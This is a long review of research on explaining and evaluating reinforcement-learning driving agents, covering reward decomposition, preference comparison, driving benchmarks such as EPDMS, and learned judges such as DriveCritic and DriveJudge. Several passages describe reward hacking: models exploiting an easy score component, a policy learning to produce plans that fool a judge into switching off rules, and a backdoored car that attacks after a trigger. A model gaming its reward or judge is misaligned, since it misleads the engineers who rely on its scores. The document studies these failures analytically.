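Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested two such tools in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained cars with a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in state $s$. This value is the discounted return the car can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The car takes the action with the highest value.

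The first tool, HIGHLIGHTS, uses these values to choose which moments to show. On the highway, it measures the importance of a state by the spread between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a car is closing in on a lorry, and its expected score is 40 points if it brakes and −10 if it accelerates. The importance of that moment is the difference, 50. On an empty road, the best and worst actions might be worth 45 and 43, so the importance would be 2 and a summary would leave that moment out. Brown and colleagues' critical states rest on a similar idea, but with a summary, a person watches the moments and needs no list of correct actions.

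The second tool, *reward decomposition*, splits each value into parts. The network has a separate output for each term $c$ in the reward, and the car chooses its action by their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

For example, a bar chart of the reward's parts shows that a car is about to change lane mainly because doing so has a higher expected reward for speed.

Septon and colleagues trained four cars with different rewards for three things:

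| Car | Changing lane | Speeding up | Being in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Of the 164 people recruited online, 127 remained after screening. Each person saw eight moments from each car's drives, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Some watched short videos, while others saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of reward terms, participants had to say which one the car prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

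People who saw the bars did significantly better than people who watched videos. HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall on the highway, although it may have helped with Fast and Furious, whose two largest rewards were fairly close. For that car, people answered correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone and 18% with random videos alone. Guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time, so the videos alone were of little use.

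The task suited the bars because people had to identify the priorities in the reward rather than judge whether the car drove acceptably. The engineer who wrote the reward already knows those priorities. The highway bars also had no separate part for crashes, so they did not show a car's expected risk of crashing.

Bars could still show consequences a designer had not foreseen. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that their car slowed at green lights to catch the next red. An engineer could split its speed reward into one part for moving and another for standing at red lights. If slowing down had the higher value only because of the red-light part, that would support their suspicion.

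### Reward bars for a waiting car

The invented car at the junction shows what the bars can add to a video. Going has two parts, $10(1-q)$ for getting across and $-20q$ for crashing, where $q$ is the probability of a crash. The values for a stalled beginner and for a skilled car whose reward favours waiting are:

| Car | Waiting | Going: getting across | Going: crashing | Going: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
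| Beginner, waiting pays 2 | 2 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Skilled, waiting pays 9 | 9 | 9.5 | −1 | 8.5 |

Both cars wait. The first predicts a crash half the time if it crosses, so an engineer who knows that safer crossing is possible would suspect that training had stalled. The second predicts a safe crossing nearly every time but still gets more reward for waiting, which suggests that the problem is the reward.

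The bars are less helpful when a beginner has the second reward. The car would expect 9 for waiting and −5 for going, and the long crash bar would suggest a stall. But the car would go on waiting even if it learned to drive well. The bars show what the car expects at its present skill, so an engineer still has to find out what reward a better driver would get.

The estimates may also be wrong. A car that almost never goes collects little new evidence about going, so its estimate for that action may date from early training or be extrapolated by the network from other situations. If that estimate is wrong, the bars will be wrong too, and HIGHLIGHTS may rank the moments incorrectly. HIGHLIGHTS also selects only from drives the policy has produced, so if a car never left its parking bay, every clip would show it there.

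An engineer can check a doubtful estimate in a simulator by forcing the car to take the action, handing control back to the policy and measuring the return. This would also allow the tools to be used with PPO, which normally estimates one value for each state instead of one for each action. But if the policy drives badly, the test would not show whether better driving is possible.

### Preference or ability

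Two cars can take different actions because they have different goals or because one drives badly. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these causes automatically in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their cars had to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. A cautious car slowed down and merged behind it, while a car with a larger reward for progress sped up and merged in front.

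The method runs one policy and stops wherever the other would choose a different action. From that state, it lets each policy drive for up to ten steps and records where each ends up. It attributes the disagreement to preference if it passes three tests:

1. Both policies are confident in their choice. The method converts each policy's action values into shares with a softmax, takes the largest share for each policy, and requires the average of the two to exceed 0.8.
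2. The policies value the starting state similarly, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Each policy values its own end state about as highly as the other policy values the other end state, again to within 0.1.

If one car likes where it ended up and the other doesn't, the method treats the disagreement as a difference in ability.

Gajcin and colleagues trained four versions of the progress-seeking car, with progress weights from 1 to 4. They compared each version with the cautious car, with a second car trained in the same way, and with a car that had only a tenth of the training and had not learned the task. The table gives the total number of disagreements over 1,000 drives, with the number attributed to preference in brackets.

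| Weight on progress | Against the cautious car | Against a car trained in the same way | Against a barely trained car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The zero in the first row is correct, because a car with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other vehicle. The three cars with larger weights merged in front, and the method found differences in preference for all of them. In the third column, two cars with the same reward and the same amount of training still disagreed about two or three times per drive, which is a warning to anyone who compares a policy with a trusted one, as Pan and colleagues did.

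These results are encouraging, but the barely trained car doesn't represent a stalled one well, because it had learned no meaningful strategy, whereas a stalled car may strongly favour one action. Suppose the beginner at the junction assigns a value of 2 to waiting and −5 to going, while a skilled car with the same reward assigns 2 and 8.5. They choose different actions, and both easily pass the confidence test. If the method scales each car's values by that car's own highest and lowest, each car's best action has a value of 1, so both pass the second test too. The same scaling could prevent the third test from separating them, and the method would then report a difference in preference between two cars with identical rewards.

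Without the scaling, the values of 2 and 8.5 would show the stall. But some scaling is necessary when cars have different rewards, because a point under one reward may not be worth a point under the other. It is safer to score both cars' drives under both rewards, as in Ng's comparison with a human driver.

The confidence test also depends on the scale of the rewards. With five actions, confidence exceeds 0.8 when one action leads each of the other four by about 2.8 points, a small margin compared with the 1,000 points for merging. Multiplying every reward by ten would make hesitant cars look confident.

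In its last step, the method turns the preference-based disagreements into a sentence for the user. In the published example, the sentence lists which of one car's coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle are larger or smaller than the other car's. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people could understand such sentences or use them to choose a car.

### Tracing a choice to earlier crashes

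A stall may start with a few bad early attempts, so it would help to know which experiences taught a car to avoid an action. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) developed a way to identify these experiences for a simple car in CARLA that stores its action values in a table. They logged every training update, so they could replay the log without certain crashes or other bad experiences and see how the trained car would have behaved. They could also keep an experience but remove its penalty.

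The car's hardest task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts. It never reached the goal when the researchers left out the bad experiences from the last 1,200 training drives, or when they removed only the penalties, so most of what the car had learned to avoid was worth avoiding.

They then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered cars failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original car choose the failing car's action. In 25 cases, removing or neutralising just one was enough. For example, the original car braked and steered left at one point because driving straight on had taken it off the road in training drive 435.

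An engineer could ask the same question about a car that never merges. If this behaviour depended on two early crashes, the engineer could reasonably suspect that learning had stalled. But replay can't show what the car would have learned next without those crashes. It might have kept trying to merge and become good at it, and the log contains none of that practice. Exact replay is also easy only with a table, and most driving policies are neural networks.

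### Marking the driving that looks wrong

Once people have found unwanted driving, they can use it to change the reward. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a system called ITERS for this. In the highway experiment, each round works as follows:

1. The car trains for 10,000 steps.
2. The system shows the user its ten highest-scoring drives.
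3. The user marks bad stretches of up to five steps and says which feature makes them bad.
4. The system makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping that feature nearly constant and randomising the rest.
5. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user would mark any new stretch.

Training then continues with the reward

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda M_t,$$

where $M_t$ is the predicted number of marks for the last five steps and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Showing the highest-scoring drives is sensible, because that is where a loophole in the reward should appear.

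The original highway reward covered speed and avoiding other vehicles but did not penalise lane changes. The user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps. With $\lambda = 2$, the car learned to change lanes about as rarely as a car trained on the true reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1, lane changes did not fall enough within 50 rounds. The cars' total rewards were nearly the same, so the researchers counted lane changes to see the improvement.

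The user in the experiment was a program that marked every offending stretch, about 123 on average. A person would have needed to look through up to 500 drives to do the same, and would probably have missed some stretches and changed their mind about others. The experiment shows that the correction works with complete and consistent feedback, but not that people can provide such feedback.

The explanation can also mislead the system. The user points to the car's sideways position, so the system randomises everything else, including the other vehicles. A car that changes lane three times to avoid a collision may then receive the same penalty as one that weaves across an empty road.

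ITERS also assumes that the reward is at fault, so an engineer should rule out a stall first. A penalty learned from marks against a stalled car could later discourage the car from waiting for a pedestrian.

### Where the network directs its attention

Some driving networks use *attention*, a mechanism that gives each item in the input a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, examined these weights in three cars trained on the same recorded traffic with different rewards:

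- The basic reward only penalises collisions, leaving the road and running red lights.
- The minimal reward adds points for progress and a penalty for leaving the route.
- The complete reward adds comfort, the speed limit and a penalty that grows as a collision gets closer than 1.5 seconds away.

They ran the cars with the minimal and complete rewards in 50 recorded scenarios of up to eight seconds each, and the car with the basic reward in only three scenarios. At each step they calculated a collision risk, from 0 when a collision was at least three seconds away to 1 at impact.

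For the car with the complete reward, attention to other road users tended to rise with risk. The mean correlation was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44) across the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure a correlation. Pooling every time step from all 50 scenarios gave a correlation of only 0.09, because some scenarios had higher risk or attention throughout.

The reward also seemed to affect what the network attended to overall. Points on the planned route received 33.5% of the attention under the minimal reward, 16.4% under the complete reward and 7.1% under the basic reward, which has no incentive for following a route. In calm traffic, the car with the complete reward attended more to other road users than the minimal-reward car did in 16 of 26 scenarios, and as much or less in the other ten.

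None of this reveals much about preferences, because a tailgater has to watch the vehicle ahead as closely as a cautious driver does. In one scenario used to compare all three cars, the car with the basic reward crashed, even though its correlation between risk and attention was 0.99, compared with about 0.77 for the cars with the complete and minimal rewards. Attention weights may also fail to reflect what influences an action, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues do not claim that the weights explain the cars' decisions.

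The comparison used one trained car per reward, and another team had trained two of the three cars. Repeating the training with the same reward would show how much attention varies by chance. An engineer can test whether a car uses an input it attends to by hiding that input and checking whether the car's actions change, as Sisask and colleagues did with stop lines.

### Whether people notice a flawed agent

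Explanations are useful for detection only if they help people find faults. In a highway study, *ACTER* (2024) showed people ten crashes with explanations, then new crashes without explanations, and asked which earlier action to change and how. People whose explanations had included alternative actions that would have prevented the crash got 42.59% right, compared with 42.22% for people whose explanations had only identified the actions responsible.

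*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for particular situations instead of watching a fixed summary. A user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it reached a certain position beside another vehicle in lane 2, then tried to hit other cars. Four of the eight people who could search identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

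Those five people had started with better guesses. Three of them considered the right answer and then rejected it, and participants complained that the clips often showed the moments around a crash but not what had caused it. With only 13 graduate students, the difference could be chance. *ASQ-IT* (2023) had already described the experiment, so it is older than its 2025 date suggests. The researchers told participants what the fault was before asking what triggered it, so the experiment tested whether people could find a cause, not whether they would notice a fault.

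A larger recent study comes closer to testing that, though it used the video game Ms. Pacman instead of driving. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents with different goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

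| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Even with the videos, people recognised the self-destructive agent only about 45% of the time. They did slightly better with the agent's own reward forecast, at 50.5%, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards.

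People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Those who read a description of the next action and felt very confident were correct in only 20.8% of their answers, which is worse than guessing. Septon and colleagues had found a similar mismatch on the highway, where the reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. A developer who asks only whether an explanation seems clear could therefore choose a worse one.

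Towers and colleagues add that their agents were sometimes bad at achieving their own goals, which may have made those goals harder to identify. A stalled car's goal would be even harder to identify.

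## Benchmark scores that disagree with human judges of driving

Watching drives takes time, so researchers mostly use formulas to compare driving models. A widely used one is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. Researchers now also train driving models to raise such scores. When a formula scores the worse of two drives higher, that training favours the worse drive.

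### How EPDMS scores a plan

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of NAVSIM. A model receives camera images and the car's recent motion from one moment in a recorded drive, and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan among other cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The score is

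$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

| Term | What earns full marks | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | Multiplied |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable surface | Multiplied |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction | Multiplied |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | Multiplied |
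| EP | Progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| TTC | No imminent collision | Weight 5 |
| LK | Keeping near the lane centre | Weight 2 |
| HC | Smooth motion, given the car's recent movement | Weight 2 |
| EC | Similar motion in successive plans | Weight 2 |

Progress can't make up for a serious crash, because a zero in any of the multiplied terms makes the whole score zero. A car that stands still on an open road and does nothing else wrong scores 11/16, or 0.69. An otherwise perfect driver would have to score zero on more than 31% of drives for standing still to have a higher average score, so the metric gives a model that can already drive little incentive to park.

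Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, would cover, capped at 1. Lane keeping gets either full marks or zero. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a car gets zero if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) adds that the check is off at junctions, where the map's lane centres may be unreliable.

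Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage test, which also scores plans from artificial views near the end of the first plan, with full simulations in nuPlan. Across 83 planners, the scores had a correlation of 0.89. The comparison left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort terms because nuPlan doesn't support them. They don't claim that the two-stage score predicts performance on real roads. Agreement between two formulas is poor evidence of what people want, whether the formulas are these two scores or a reward and CARLA's driving score.

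### Passing a stopped vehicle

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane. One plan moves partly out of the lane to pass it with a safe gap. It makes 95% of the reference progress but gets zero for lane keeping. Another plan stays in the lane, slows down and makes 60% of the reference progress. If both are perfect otherwise, they score

$$\text{pass: } \frac{5(0.95) + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2}{16} = 0.859, \qquad \text{stay: } \frac{5(0.60) + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2}{16} = 0.875.$$

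Staying behind the van scores higher than passing it, although many people would rather pass. Passing fails the lane-keeping check, which lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress, so staying scores higher whenever it loses less progress than that.

Cao and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a filter that removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. So if the human passed the van, the passing plan gets full marks for lane keeping and scores 0.984.

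*Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a bug in NAVSIM's second version that left human drivers' errors unfiltered, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the fix separately. The filter can also pass too many plans, because it excuses any plan that breaks a rule the human driver also broke, whether or not the plan resembles what the human did. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examined lane-keeping failures that the filter had turned into passes. Only 9.1% of these plans stayed within half a metre of the human's path, and 64.0% would have failed the lane-keeping check even with that path as the reference line.

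The filter also does little for a cautious driver, because it acts only on outright failures, and a driver who slows down for a good reason usually gets a partial score for progress.

### The score as a training target

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how benchmark scores have become rewards. Engineers first train a model to imitate human drives and then improve it, often by reinforcement learning. Some use EPDMS or its predecessor directly as the reward. The developers of IRL-VLA train a network to predict EPDMS-based scores and then use PPO to maximise the predictions. The method in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) also learns from alternative trajectories with benchmark scores.

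Most of the reinforcement learning methods in the survey use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each scene, the model proposes several plans. If plan $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.

Without a working filter, a group containing only the two plans for the stopped van would have rewards of 0.859 for passing and 0.875 for staying, which give advantages of −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the passing plan had crashed and scored zero, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A small error in the score can therefore change the model as much as a collision would. Real groups usually contain more plans, and some variants of GRPO account for how much the rewards vary.

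Yang and colleagues warn that a model may also improve a combined score by exploiting one easy component. The NAVSIM leaderboard from March 2026 shows how a combined score can hide trade-offs. LTF, a model that imitates human drives, scored 25.1 out of 100, while ZTRS, which learns from trajectory scores without imitation, scored 48.1. In the first stage of the test, ZTRS stayed on the drivable surface more often (97.5% against 79.5%) but scored lower on progress (66.6 against 84.1) and extended comfort (44.0 against 79.1). People may well accept that trade-off, since leaving the road is dangerous, but the overall score doesn't show that the car became slower and less comfortable.

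### Human drives that fall short of full marks

Song and colleagues audited EPDMS by using it to score the recorded human drives. The drivers were trained operators, yet they averaged only 0.92 on the scenes used to train models and 0.90 on the test scenes. Song and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to lane keeping and progress, which both averaged 0.87 on the test scenes.

After weighting, lost progress lowers the score by about 0.04 and lost lane keeping by about 0.016. Obedience to traffic lights averaged 0.97, which lowers the score by about 0.03 because it multiplies everything else. Some of those failures may be errors in the recorded data. Cao and colleagues name faulty labels as one reason for their filter. The filter can't have been active in the audit, because it would have prevented any human drive from losing marks for lane keeping. The audit is therefore stronger evidence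 against unfiltered scores than against filtered ones.

An imperfect score for a human doesn't prove that the formula is wrong, because people drive badly too. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used another collection of recordings to select human driving that scored poorly under EPDMS-style rules, then asked annotators whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators judged about 85% of the 33,577 two-second stretches reasonable. The rest included running a red light and cutting a corner through the oncoming lane. Most of the low scores were therefore false alarms, but a filter that excused everything the human did would also have excused the real faults.

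### The 5,730 pairs in DriveCritic

To compare the formula with human choices, Song and colleagues assembled 5,730 pairs of drives, each consisting of a human drive and an alternative from a large library of trajectories. They used two kinds of pair:

- **Lane against progress.** One drive leaves the lane centre and makes good progress. The other keeps to the lane but makes less progress, by at least 20 percentage points. In some pairs the human left the lane centre, and in others the alternative did.
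- **Progress only.** The human made at most 75% of the reference progress, and the alternative made at least 20 percentage points more. Both drives are perfect on every other term.

In the test set, the annotator preferred the human drive in 608 of 663 lane-against-progress pairs (91.7%) and in 304 of 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%). EPDMS matched the annotator's preference in 41.4% of all test pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

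That figure doesn't estimate how often EPDMS fails in ordinary traffic, because Song and colleagues chose scenes where they suspected it would fail. In a progress-only pair, the formula always gives the faster drive a higher score, so its agreement with the annotator is 39.6%, the share of these pairs in which the annotator also preferred the faster drive.

The labels also have limits. The main author was the test set's only annotator and discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with the labels. For the training set, Song and colleagues assumed that the human drive was better in every lane-against-progress pair and used the language model GPT-5 to label the progress-only pairs. With instructions based on the annotator's guidelines, GPT-5 matched the annotator on 82% of the progress-only pairs in the test set.

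### Training a judge

Song and colleagues used these pairs to train a vision-language model with seven billion parameters as a judge, also called DriveCritic. It receives images from three cameras, a map with both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of the two drives.

The model first learned to imitate GPT-5's explanations of the correct answers for 1,100 pairs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the labelled drive and using the required format. Its agreement with the annotator rose from 48.0% before training to 64.5% after imitation and 76.0% after reinforcement learning.

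In Song and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the untrained model, which stayed at 46.4%. Sun and colleagues found the same with their own judge, which went from 56.4% to 56.5% without the first stage and from 58.8% to 80.6% with it. Both runs used the same reward, so the judge that skipped the first stage had stalled. Judges can get stuck for the same reason as driving policies, because both learn only from outputs they already produce.

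DriveCritic's choice between two drives can also depend on their order. When Song and colleagues swapped the order, the choice stayed the same in only 81.8% of pairs.

Sun and colleagues' DriveJudge selects which of seven rules apply to a scene, and a program then calculates the score from those rules alone, so DriveJudge doesn't choose between drives directly. For a car passing a stopped lorry, it might drop the lane-keeping rule but keep the rules on collisions and progress.

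Its first training stage used the annotated human drives. When people had judged a drive reasonable but one rule scored it low, Sun and colleagues marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene. The second stage used DriveCritic's training pairs and gave a reward of 1 whenever the resulting scores ranked the preferred drive higher.

### The pairs that disappeared from the test

Sun and colleagues report that DriveJudge agreed with human choices more often than any other method they tried. But before testing, they removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs by hand because they considered the preference ambiguous. In their example, one car creeps forward and the other stands still.

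| Method | All 1,166 pairs | Remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Choose the drive closest to the human's path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | Not tested | 82.8% |

The distance method always chooses the human drive, whose distance from itself is zero. Its score of 78.2% on the full set therefore reflects how often the labels favour the human drive, yet it beats DriveCritic's 76.0%. The method isn't a usable judge, because nobody has a human recording of every scene in which a car might drive. But the comparison shows that a judge could do well on this test mostly by recognising which trajectory came from a person.

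The same method also shows which pairs Sun and colleagues probably removed. People preferred the human drive in 912 of the original pairs, and a score of 70.5% on the smaller set corresponds to 608 pairs. The difference is 304, which is exactly the number of pairs removed, so unless some labels were changed, people had preferred the human drive in all of them. The annotator also preferred the human drive in exactly 304 progress-only pairs, so these are very likely the ones removed.

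The results for EPDMS support this explanation. It was right on about 483 pairs in the full test and about 487 in the smaller one, so its apparent improvement from 41.4% to 56.5% came almost entirely from removing pairs it got wrong.

If this is correct, the faster drive is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair, so the test can no longer measure whether a judge recognises when a car should hold back for reasons the other rules miss. DriveJudge's 6.5-point lead over DriveCritic may still be real, but DriveJudge also trained on a reduced set of pairs. If DriveCritic trained on the original set, it learned from cautious choices that no longer earn credit on this test.

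Sun and colleagues' other test, which doesn't use pairs, measured how well DriveJudge separated reasonable from unreasonable human driving in 1,083 short stretches. Its AUROC was 78.9%, compared with 57.7% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. DriveJudge and its training data came from the same annotation effort, so the result doesn't show how it would do with annotators elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues scored eight finished planning models with both EPDMS and DriveJudge, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. Scoring errors on unusual scenes can largely cancel out in an average over thousands of scenes. They matter more in training, where the model learns from the score of each plan in each scene.

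### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses human ratings more directly in a benchmark for driving models. According to Song and colleagues, expert raters provide and score three reference trajectories for each scene, and the benchmark scores a model's plan based on the closest one. At the stopped van, raters might give 9 for passing with a wide gap, 6 for waiting and 3 for squeezing past. A plan close to the first would score about 9, even if the recorded driver had waited.

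Unlike distance from a single human path, the Rater Feedback Score gives credit for several good ways to drive. Yang and colleagues list a higher rater score for Fast-dDrive than for NoRD (7.82 against 7.71), although Fast-dDrive's plans were on average slightly further from the human's path.

Collecting ratings for every scene is expensive, and Song and colleagues object that no public guidelines explain the difference between a 7 and an 8. Three references may also be too few for a busy junction. If a plan resembles none of them, there is no close human judgement to score it against, and such plans become more likely as training moves a model away from ordinary human driving.

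### Whose preference the judge learns

One annotator made all the choices behind the 60.4% preference for the human drive, so the split reflects the same person sometimes preferring caution and sometimes progress, rather than disagreement between people. The 304 removed pairs are better evidence of disagreement. Song and colleagues had kept only pairs they thought showed a clear preference, but Sun and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, later found about a quarter of those pairs too ambiguous to use.

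Passengers might reasonably disagree about many of these scenes. Someone late for a train may want the car to creep forward in a queue, while someone reading may prefer it to stay still. No single standard can satisfy both. Averaging several people's ratings can hide this disagreement, because a drive that everyone finds acceptable may get the same average as one that half of them love and half hate.

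Some researchers therefore adapt the standard to the driver. Song and colleagues describe StyleDrive, which adjusts parts of EPDMS to match different driving styles. Yang and colleagues' survey covers Drive My Way, which fits a driving model to a person's habits and to requests in ordinary language. Drive My Way's driving score of 82.7 on a CARLA benchmark shows that a personalised car can still complete its routes competently. The score doesn't measure whether the car drives as its owner wants, because the benchmark applies the same rules to everyone.

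A reward for personalised driving would also need to keep choices that put other people at risk out of the passenger's control. A passenger can choose a slower start at a green light without much effect on others, but a smaller gap to a cyclist endangers the cyclist.

### When the judge becomes the reward

Song and colleagues suggest that a judge such as DriveCritic could guide reinforcement learning, and Sun and colleagues propose the same for DriveJudge. Neither team has tested this. Their experiments measured how well the judges assess plans from recorded scenes, not how a driving model would behave after training to maximise the judges' scores.

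Researchers already use language models this way for related tasks. *DriveRX* (2025) trains a model to reason about driving scenes and uses another language model to score its answers. On 300 examples, those scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average ratings of three people. For a smaller judge from the same family, the correlation was 0.50. Both correlations come from before anyone optimised a model against the judges, and they could break down afterwards, as the correlation between average speed and short commutes did in the merging task.

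DriveJudge has a feature that could make this worse. Its full formula replaces each multiplied term $s$ with

$$g\,s + (1-g),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the judge applies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. When $g$ is 0, the term equals 1 whatever the car does. The multiplied terms include collisions. The judge's instructions say that collision checks should always matter when other road users are visible, but the formula would let a mistaken judge switch off the collision penalty.

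The judge also receives the planned trajectory when it selects which rules apply. A model trained on its scores might therefore learn to produce plans that look like justified exceptions. For example, it could drift out of its lane near a row of cones because the judge usually drops the lane-keeping rule there. Engineers could reduce this risk by always applying the collision rules and having the judge select the others before it receives the plan. New human comparisons after training would show whether the model's driving had improved or it had only learned to exploit the judge's errors.

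Yang and colleagues mention a less ambitious use of DriveCritic, which is to select the best of several plans while the car drives, with no further training. This has a similar weakness, because the more plans DriveCritic has to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them scores well only because DriveCritic misjudges it. If all the plans are poor, even a perfect judge can only select a poor one.

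### Evidence from vehicles on the road

Reinforcement learning is now used beyond simulated cars, but published research covers only part of what runs in vehicles on public roads. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, generates written explanations of its decisions. According to Yang and colleagues, its developers train it using reinforcement learning with a penalty for explanations that don't match the car's action. They report that the model responds in 99 milliseconds, about the length of one simulator step in many of the experiments described earlier.

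Yang and colleagues also list real-vehicle tests of three other recent systems, HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2. The results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, traffic situations and measures all differ. Some teams have begun to train on records of human drivers taking over from the software. These records are valuable because they show driving that somebody rejected on a real road, though the driver may have taken over because of a faulty sensor or nervousness.

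Benchmark scores are also used with practical driving software. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* page explains how its analysis tools calculate EPDMS for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Engineers can use the score to assess a system without training on it. Errors in the score may then mislead them but don't directly change how the car drives.

None of the driving studies described so far traces an incident on a public road to a policy that was stuck in a local optimum or trained on a misspecified reward. That is weak evidence that such incidents don't happen, because the studies used simulators and recorded drives and did not investigate crashes. Tracing an incident to either cause would also be difficult. If a driverless car stopped in a junction and blocked traffic, investigators would first have to rule out a perception error, a hand-written safety rule and a remote operator's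 instruction. They would then need the reward function and the trained policy to find out whether another policy could have earned more reward by driving on.
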